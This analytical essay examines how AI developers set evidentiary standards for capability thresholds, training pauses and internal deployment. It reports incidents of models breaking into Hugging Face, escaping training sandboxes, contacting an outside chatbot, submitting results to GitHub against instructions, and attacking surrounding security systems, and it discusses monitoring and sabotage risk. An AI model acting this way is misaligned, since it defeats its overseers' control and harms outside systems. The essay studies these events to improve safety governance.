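Anthropic used a rule-out test in May 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards called ASL-3. The relevant threshold concerned models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The company could no longer establish this, so it adopted the stronger safeguards without showing that any model had crossed the threshold.

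Anthropic's policy did not specify how far below the threshold a model had to be, leaving that margin to the company's judgement. The first version had required a sixfold scaling buffer between the tested model and the threshold, but Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to predict what buffer a developer needed.

The new safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the blocks, and tighter security. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had put them in place at reasonable cost. This resembles the 19:1 case, in which a precaution costs little enough to be worth taking even if it probably isn't needed.

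Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the company's entry-level AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

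Anthropic nevertheless published a sabotage risk report for the model on the same day. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The company therefore did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This makes sense when the required response is a document, because an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. It would not work for a halt, because a company can't halt and also treat the model as cleared.

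### OpenAI's two findings about Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves doubtful cases to judgement. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores alongside other evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework has no general rule for evidence that remains inconclusive.

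The framework's higher level of danger is called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, known as zero-days, of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The prescribed response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

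On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. These measures were less than the full halt prescribed for a Critical model, though OpenAI also paused some training that summer.

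Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra's knowledge of past flaws made this score weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw in one task, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

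The strongest evidence came from longer trials against real software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

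Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A sceptic who wanted proof that the model had crossed the threshold could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and that Irregular's results were evidence against a crossing. Under a rule-out test, the evidence was clearly too weak to rule one out. OpenAI avoided a long argument about the definition by strengthening its safeguards on August 7, before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

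Outsiders had less time to examine the final decision. On September 1, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not give a date for general release. OpenAI released Astra with new safeguards two days later.

It was also unclear in advance what a Critical finding would require. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, still described the revision as future work. If a company hasn't defined the required safeguards when a model approaches the threshold, it has to decide how long the halt will last while the model is already on hold.

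### How OpenAI treated doubt about biology

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, which would put it at the level called High. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
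|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third test's result is above or below its threshold depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. Counting them as successes is right for a rule-out test, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. With three of the four results above their thresholds, OpenAI took the precaution of treating Astra as High, and noted that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change this classification.

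OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level for biology, which includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. It gave Astra four prediction tasks, such as ranking which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI described three of those thresholds as difficult to set, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks were also stand-ins for the dangerous work, so low scores rule out the Critical level only if a model that could do that work would also have done well on them.

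OpenAI had already built the safeguards for a High model, so treating Astra as High added relatively little burden, while a Critical finding could have stopped development. The cost formula would justify requiring stronger evidence for a Critical finding than for a High one if the extra losses from a halt outweighed the extra harm from a new pathogen. OpenAI does not give this as its reason, and the higher requirement would also be convenient for a company that wanted to avoid a halt.

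### Google's alerts and tracked levels

Google DeepMind tries to detect that a model is nearing a threshold before it gets there. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. "Early-warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to a level, and an "alert threshold" below the level marks the point where a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

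Suppose a score of 70 on some test corresponds to the dangerous level. If models gain more than 15 points between assessments only one time in twenty, a company could set the alert at 55. If better prompts might add another 5 points, it should set the alert at 50. The gap between the alert and the dangerous level matters because, as Barrett and colleagues noted, DeepMind assumes that if a model scores below the alert level, the models DeepMind develops before the next round of tests will also be below the dangerous level.

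When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan, with help from outside experts where needed. Most plans involve extra safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. Setting the threshold low does little harm, because an alert only triggers an investigation. However, a company under pressure to release could move the threshold each time a model reaches it.

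In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. A model at a tracked level gets an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. A model at a Critical level needs a safety case as well.

The tracked level for stealth is defined by a rule-out test. A model reaches it when, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so the danger does not have to be proven. Anthropic's similar threshold for models used in high-stakes settings applies once it is plausible that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

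A model reaches Google's first Critical level for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can therefore confirm that a model has crossed this threshold only after the acceleration has begun. It has good evidence for judging this, since it can see how much its own researchers have sped up, and it doubts that outsiders will put more effort than it does into using models to accelerate AI development.

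### When every model passes the test

Anthropic calls its position on biology, where quick tests no longer settle the matter either way, a "zone of ambiguity".

Suppose every model that can help make a weapon passes a certain biology quiz, but only 10% of harmless models do. Failing the quiz rules out the danger, and passing it lowers the probability that a model is below the threshold from, say, 85% to 36%. A few years later, harmless models know much more biology, and 95% of them pass. Passing now lowers the probability only from 85% to 84%. If the company relies on the quiz to rule out danger, it will treat almost every later model as having crossed the threshold. If it instead requires proof that a model has crossed, it can't get that proof from the quiz.

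The obvious remedy is harder tests, and these are easier to build for cyberattacks than for biology. Once models had mastered the tests OpenAI used for the High level in cybersecurity, the company retired them and let Astra attack real software in a closed laboratory, where an attack either works or fails. Biology has no equally direct test, and laboratory trials like the one Anthropic supported are too slow to keep up with new models.

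The same ambiguity now applies to a higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

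In May 2025, uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards. Treating the higher threshold differently may be reasonable if the further safeguards would cost much more or the company is now more confident. But the higher threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which makes wrongly clearing a model more dangerous.

### Redefining a threshold as models approach it

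A company can also resolve its doubts by changing how it defines the threshold. Anthropic revised the wording of its thresholds three times between April and July 2026.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April, clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant the overall rate, which would not necessarily double if researchers became twice as productive. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet the threshold.

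Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, from May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to match more closely the danger it was worried about. The threshold it had set in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. To cross the current threshold, a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon without recruiting one. A model that made such a team much more productive, but still left it needing the specialist, might have crossed the older threshold but not the current one.

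In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic revisited the threshold for automated research. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and the existing trend may continue if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI. The company also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

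The argument for version 3.4 is fair but has a weakness. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it again, so the pace looks normal. If the shortage ended, the pace would double almost at once. Anthropic would have had no earlier finding to prepare it, even though the tools had been able to double the rate all along. The policy partly covers this case because it also counts a rate that Anthropic expects to double, but only if Anthropic foresees the change.

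In both clarifications of the research threshold, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder for a model to meet. This doesn't prove bad faith, because Anthropic wrote the definitions before the models existed and publishes its changes with reasons. But Williams and Freund reported that burdensome consequences had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare a crossing, and the same incentive applies when it chooses between two readings of a threshold.

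A company can get similar relief by changing the safeguards it requires once a model crosses the threshold. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stronger safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards than from the few employees able to steal a model.

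An outside review suggests that a lot can depend on such definitions. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and to other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Under a rule-out test, the models would then be treated as having crossed it, unless "plausible" here means a chance small enough for the standard to allow.

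When a company changes its definition of a capability threshold, it could apply both the old and new wording to the next few models and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the change affected the decision, including when a model was cleared only because of the new definition. The company could also apply the old wording to any model already in testing, for the same reason that Wald's testers had to fix their limits before looking at the data.

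### False alarms

A good rule-out test produces mostly false alarms. If 20 models each have an 85% chance of being below a threshold, a company applying the 0.95 standard will treat all 20 as having crossed it, though on average only three will have. Staff who remember the other 17 may start to treat the finding as a formality, and managers may press for a looser standard.

The standard can still be right despite the false alarms. In the invented example, 17 sets of unneeded safeguards cost $510 million, while three missed crossings would cost about $1.7 billion. But people lose patience with precautions more easily than they appreciate the harm those precautions prevent. Outsiders may also discount the warnings, as Anthropic found with biology.

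Companies seldom check whether these alarms were correct once the safeguards are in place, so it is hard to measure how often they are false. OpenAI did check with Astra, and the alarm was correct. For biology, OpenAI was still applying the High level as a precaution in September 2026, more than a year after warning that its models were approaching that level.

To keep the rule credible, a company could record its estimated probability of a crossing each time it applies the rule and set a date for reviewing the finding. If the estimates average 15% and about three in 20 models are later confirmed to have crossed, the rule is working as intended. If none in 50 are, the company has evidence that its estimates are too high and can correct them without loosening the standard. This works only if the models differ enough, since 50 minor versions of one model provide little more evidence than a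 single case.

Reusing safeguards also makes false alarms less expensive for a company. Applying existing classifiers to a new model costs much less than building them, which raises the cost ratio and strengthens the case for continuing. But the classifiers also block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers, so a company that counts only its own engineering costs will underestimate the harm of a false alarm.

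## The standard during training

Before a model exists to be tested for dangerous abilities, its developer has to decide whether to train it. The developer then has to keep deciding whether to continue as the model becomes more capable. The illustrative standard for continuing training, 0.80, is the lowest of the five, but this stage also has the least evidence.

### What a developer can show before the run

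A developer can forecast what the new model will be able to do, for example by training smaller models the same way, plotting their test scores against the computing power used to train them, and extending the line. Suppose a company forecasts a score of 50 on a hacking test whose danger level is 60, and its last ten forecasts were all within 10 points. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to track records, the chance that this one will also be within 10 points is 11/12, or about 0.92. That would meet a standard of 0.80 but not one of 0.95. However, the rule assumes that the new run is like the earlier ones, and companies often pay for a large run because they are trying something new.

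According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed threshold. Perplexity tends to improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, so they can often predict it. But it doesn't measure whether the model can break into a browser. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI has left open where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass it.

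A developer can also make claims about the environment where the model will train, and these need less extrapolation. Staff and existing models can attack the real sandboxes before the new model goes into them. The new model may be a better attacker than any of these testers, so they should be given help that the new model won't have, such as the sandbox's source code or a working password.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists information a company could share with the public or trusted partners before a training run, including how much computing power it expects to use, how much biological sequence data the model will learn from, whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold, and how staff will monitor it. Outsiders could later compare these statements with what happened to judge how far to trust the company's next forecast.

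### Building the case as the run goes on

Buhl and colleagues intended safety cases to inform decisions about both development, which includes training, and deployment. Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually start work on a safety case when development begins and continue until the system goes out of service.

Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they should address. For a training run, the boundary should include the sandboxes, the services the sandboxes share, the monitoring, and everyone with access to the model's weights. Long points out that engineers usually argue about harm from intended use, not from an adversary. That approach suits training poorly because the model itself may be attacking its sandbox.

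Once the boundary is drawn, the developer can write out the claims and leave blanks for the evidence. If no planned test could provide the evidence for a claim, the developer should change the plan before spending the money. It can then choose checkpoints, when it will save and test a copy of the partly trained model. If a model is likely to gain 5 points a week on a dangerous skill and the margin is 10 points, monthly tests are too far apart.

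Suppose the invented model's developer is planning its next large run. The board considers the company's forecasts and the state of its sandboxes, and puts the odds that the run is safe at 7:3. That is a probability of 0.70, which is too low to go ahead. The company then does a smaller run under full monitoring. The board estimates that a safe setup would complete this run without a serious incident 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 3. A clean result therefore raises the odds to 7:1, a probability of 0.875, which is above the required 0.80.

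A standard of 0.80 means odds of 4:1, and the odds that the run is safe are now 7:1. The run will therefore no longer meet the standard if a new finding is more than 1.75 (7 / 4) times as likely in an unsafe run as in a safe one. Suppose the board thinks an unsafe model is twice as likely as a safe one to probe its sandbox for weaknesses. One such attempt would lower the odds to 3.5:1, or a probability of 0.78, and the company should stop the run.

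The developer should write this condition down before the run starts, because a deadline can make almost any warning seem minor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised security concerns with top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

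OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training add internal checks on the safety documentation. As 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a second team member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

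Giving each reviewer a veto makes the standard stricter than the stated threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 0.80 probability of safety, and three reviewers estimate 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75. The average and two of the three estimates are above the threshold, but the third reviewer can still stop the run. If the company already used the cost ratio to set the threshold, it may be adding caution twice. The veto is easier to defend as protection against commercial pressure, which could push up all the reviewers' estimates together.

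### What the companies' frameworks require

Companies have long treated further training as a separate decision from deployment. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the original framework's separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development once a model reaches the High level. It requires safeguards against misuse or the model's own misbehaviour during development only at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans a release. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, was not involved in the July 2026 incident that led to the pause. The models involved were therefore below Critical, and the framework did not require those safeguards during their development.

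Google lets development continue on a model that has reached one of its danger levels if the security of the weights is adequate. It requires a finding that other safeguards have made the risk acceptable only before external deployment or, for some risks, before high-risk internal deployment. This makes sense for misuse, since a terrorist would have to steal the model to use it while only its developers have access. It makes less sense for a model that might act on its own initiative. Google says it applies safeguards during training where appropriate, which leaves the company to decide when they are appropriate.

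Google can also count its security as adequate if it matches what other companies give similar models, so weak security could pass if the whole industry's were weak. Google may wait until a model reaches a danger level before choosing specific safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, warns that putting off such details limits what anyone can assess before the risks materialise.

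Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying development only in the two situations described earlier, both of which depend on what competitors have. An escape during training would not by itself oblige the company to stop.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Anthropic had by then found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, so it would need to show what had changed since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, and Anthropic's policy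 relies mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work to decide what could safely resume.

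OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was doing smaller runs to study how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The invented company did the same when its odds were only 7:3.

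The company said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". It gave no figure for how strong, so outsiders could not tell whether a later decision to go ahead met the new standard.

OpenAI restarted the held run on August 28, ten days after the announcement, and explained that its new safety and security requirements were in place. That shows staff had finished a list of tasks, which is weaker than showing that the run was likely to be safe. The company published some test results for Astra on September 1, but the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra.

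One of the tests imitated the July incident by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of trials. Astra never did, which is a large improvement. The number of trials limits what this result shows about rare failures. Even 100 trials without an attempt would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%, and a long training run gives a model far more than 100 opportunities. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

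On September 20, about three weeks after the restart, a research model found a gap in the controls on a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with more alignment work, so training may be less reversible than it sounds.

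The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training had resumed by late October. This time OpenAI gave a fuller account of its evidence. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Such a test is better evidence than a list of controls because it shows whether the controls hold. But OpenAI had also attacked its own environments before the August restart, and a model still escaped.

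### The 30-minute rule as a presumption

OpenAI's August changes included a rule for serious alerts during training. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power used to run the model). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole cost of a training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the expense will reduce profits and make it harder for newcomers to build frontier models.

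If the system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's rule works as a presumption in favour of stopping. Nobody has to keep justifying the run until there is an alert. The teams must then treat the violation as real unless they can show otherwise. A presumption in American federal law would only require them to produce some evidence of a false alarm. OpenAI's rule also gives them the burden of persuasion, with a very high standard of proof and a deadline.

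The cost formula supports a rule this strict. Suppose pausing for a few hours because of a false alarm costs $200,000, and letting a real violation continue would do $20 million of harm. The ratio of harm to cost is 100:1, so staff should be more than 99% sure that the alert is false before they let the activity go on. Even if only one alert in 20 is real, continuing has an expected cost of $1 million and pausing one of $190,000. The 0.80 standard for the run as a whole is lower because it assumes that a wrongful hold means a long delay, which costs much more than a few hours' pause.

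The rule still leaves a fast-moving model a lot of time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning, and the teams then have 30 more minutes to decide. In the September escape, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A company should therefore test its shutdown system as often as it tests its monitor.

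OpenAI's September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In the September escape, somebody acknowledged the alert in time, so this safeguard alone would not have stopped the run. An acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen the alert, so the rule also needs a deadline for resolving it, like the one in the August version.

By November, OpenAI had tightened the arrangements again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train offline, that work stops automatically if the monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When the monitoring detects internet access, staff no longer get half an hour to argue that the alert is false. The alert therefore creates what lawyers call a "conclusive" presumption, one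 that no evidence can rebut. That suits this case because a model in an offline environment should not be online, whatever the explanation.

### Whether the standard should be lower during training

The best argument for a low standard is that training produces evidence that a developer can't get any other way. A company that demanded a standard of 0.995 before training would never have a finished model to test. Even tests on a finished model can miss things. In 2026, during limited, monitored use of an internal model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI noticed unwanted behavior that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access and wrote new tests. A mistake in training is also easier to correct than one after release, if someone notices it and the harm hasn't spread outside the company.

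However, a model in training may be more dangerous than the released version. Its developers may not have finished teaching it to behave safely, and they deliberately give it hard problems that reward finding ways around obstacles. If it breaks into another organisation's computers, the harm to that organisation is the same whether or not the model has been released.

Theft of the weights is even harder to undo, because it resembles giving them to the worst possible user. Suppose theft would do as much harm as wrongly publishing the weights, for which the illustrative ratio was 999:1, and that weak security means a 1-in-20 chance of theft during the run. If a delay does about as much harm in both cases, the ratio for the security claim is about 50:1 and the standard is 0.98.

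A single figure of 0.80 for the whole run would hide this. The developer should have to be at least 98% sure that the weights are secure, and could then accept more doubt about the model's behavior inside its sandbox. The invented company's 0.875 is compatible with that if the company is 98% sure that the weights are secure and, if they are, 89% sure of everything else.

The lower standard for behaviour depends on the sandbox. Suppose a training run with internet access has a cost ratio of 16:1, which calls for a standard of 0.94. If working offline would prevent three-quarters of the harm from an unsafe model, the ratio falls to 4:1 and the standard to 0.80. A company that wants to train under the lower standard should first have to show that the model is offline. If it later connects the model to the internet for a more realistic exercise, the standard goes back to 0.94.

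## The standard for use inside the company

The first people to use a finished model are usually its developer's staff. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. By February 2026 the company was using the model heavily in research, training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. The illustrative standard for internal use is 0.95, up from 0.80 for continuing training, because the model now works on real systems instead of practice tasks.

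### Why internal use needs its own standard

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave the first full account of the problem and described two main dangers. A company could use its models to automate AI research, with each model speeding up work on the next, and lose control before anyone outside noticed. Or a small group could gain great power from models that nobody else had. Both dangers can arise without a release, so a rule that requires proof of safety only at release would miss them.

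Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the first danger. It covers models that an organisation relies on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and deceive people. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The developer might then approve a dangerous successor.

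Internal users may also have fewer restrictions than customers. Some companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question on whether developers limit these versions to staff with a research need, and for how long. Customers and independent researchers find many faults after a release, but until then only people the company lets in can look for them.

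The illustrative cost ratio is 19:1 for internal deployment and 199:1 for general release. A higher ratio for general release makes sense for misuse, since a company can vet its employees but not the public. For sabotage by the model, internal deployment could need the higher ratio. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that a misaligned model (one whose goals conflict with its developer's) is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use.

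Anthropic's February report is mainly about sabotage that would raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. That increase is as bad as directly creating a 1% chance of catastrophe. The 19:1 ratio is therefore reasonable only if staff could find and undo most of what an unsafe model did. A board that planned to let a model train and test its own successor would need a much higher ratio for sabotage, perhaps higher than the ratio for release.

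### Approval before use and explanation afterwards

Once a model reaches one of Google's levels for AI research or misalignment, a governance body inside the company must find the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal use begins. Google's framework defines a "high-risk internal deployment" as one with the "potential to enable severe threat scenarios", such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Using a model to draft emails would not need approval.

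This body also needs a safety case at the critical levels. It doesn't need one at the lower, tracked level for stealth, where Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. In both cases, the people who want to use the model bear the burden of persuasion, because the high-risk use cannot start unless the governance body is convinced.

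The approval rule does not apply to misuse. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insiders. That is plausible for a lone employee who wants to build a weapon, but less so for Apollo's second danger, because a company's leaders control those checks and restrictions. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate research, developers should make a strong argument that even insiders with the greatest access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

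Google's rule also depends on Google finding out in time that a model has reached a capability level. The framework requires a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but not before its first high-risk internal use. Google does assess models at other points and can see whether its own research is speeding up, but a model could still work on that research for months before the full assessment. Requiring the assessment before the first high-risk internal use would close this gap.

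Anthropic relies more on explanation after the fact. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risk than its last report described, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In legal terms, Anthropic has a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. It must provide an argument, but it can keep using the model even if nobody outside the company accepts that argument. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow decision delays publication.

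Suppose an unsafe model would do $190 million of harm, spread evenly over a year. About $16 million would occur in the 30 days before publication, and a good analysis might help prevent the rest. But if all the harm came from one act in the first week, such as corrupting a successor's training data, the analysis would come too late. An analysis published after use begins works for harm that builds up slowly and that people can reverse. Anthropic does not rely entirely on such an analysis, since its August report describes a review before internal deployment. California also requires reports to the state about the risks of internal use.

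OpenAI's November 2026 account separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and combines checks before and during use. For internal deployment, it calls for alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour. In December, OpenAI added simulated deployment to its methods. Checking both before and during use is sensible because some failures appear only when a model does real jobs. But monitoring can replace proof before use only if it would catch the harm in time for someone to stop it.

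### What OpenAI learned from limited use

A small deployment can reveal unexpected behaviour, such as that which led OpenAI to pause a long-running internal model in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the failures of this model, which had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model got out of its sandbox and submitted them there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked result was harmless, but closing the submission would have done just as little to contain a dangerous one.

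Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so their record would have been poor evidence about this model, which differed from them mainly in its persistence. The company also found that a series of actions could be unacceptable even when each one looked harmless, so a monitor that judged each action separately would miss the problem.

During the pause, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

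The small scale of the deployment limited the damage, as intended. The evidence for restarting was weaker, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around certain failures and then tested them on those same failures. The replay would not have revealed a new kind of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is a good reason to have restored only limited access.

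### Two ways to close a gap in the proof

The hypothetical company has now finished training its model. After the small monitored run, the odds that the system was safe were 7:1. Tests on the finished model give results that are twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so the odds rise to 14:1, a probability of 0.933. Company-wide use requires a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19:1, so the board should not approve it yet.

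One option is to narrow how the company uses the model. Suppose that, with company-wide use, wrongly clearing the model would cost $190 million and wrongly holding it would cost $10 million, which gives the ratio of 19:1. The company could keep the model away from security code and training data, and require a person to approve every change it makes. With these limits, a wrongful clearance would cost $54 million, and a wrongful hold would cost $6 million because the model would be less useful. The ratio would fall to 9:1 and the standard to 0.90, which the model meets.

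| Use | Expected cost of clearing | Expected cost of holding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide | $12.7 million | $9.3 million | Hold |
| Narrow | $3.6 million | $5.6 million | Clear |

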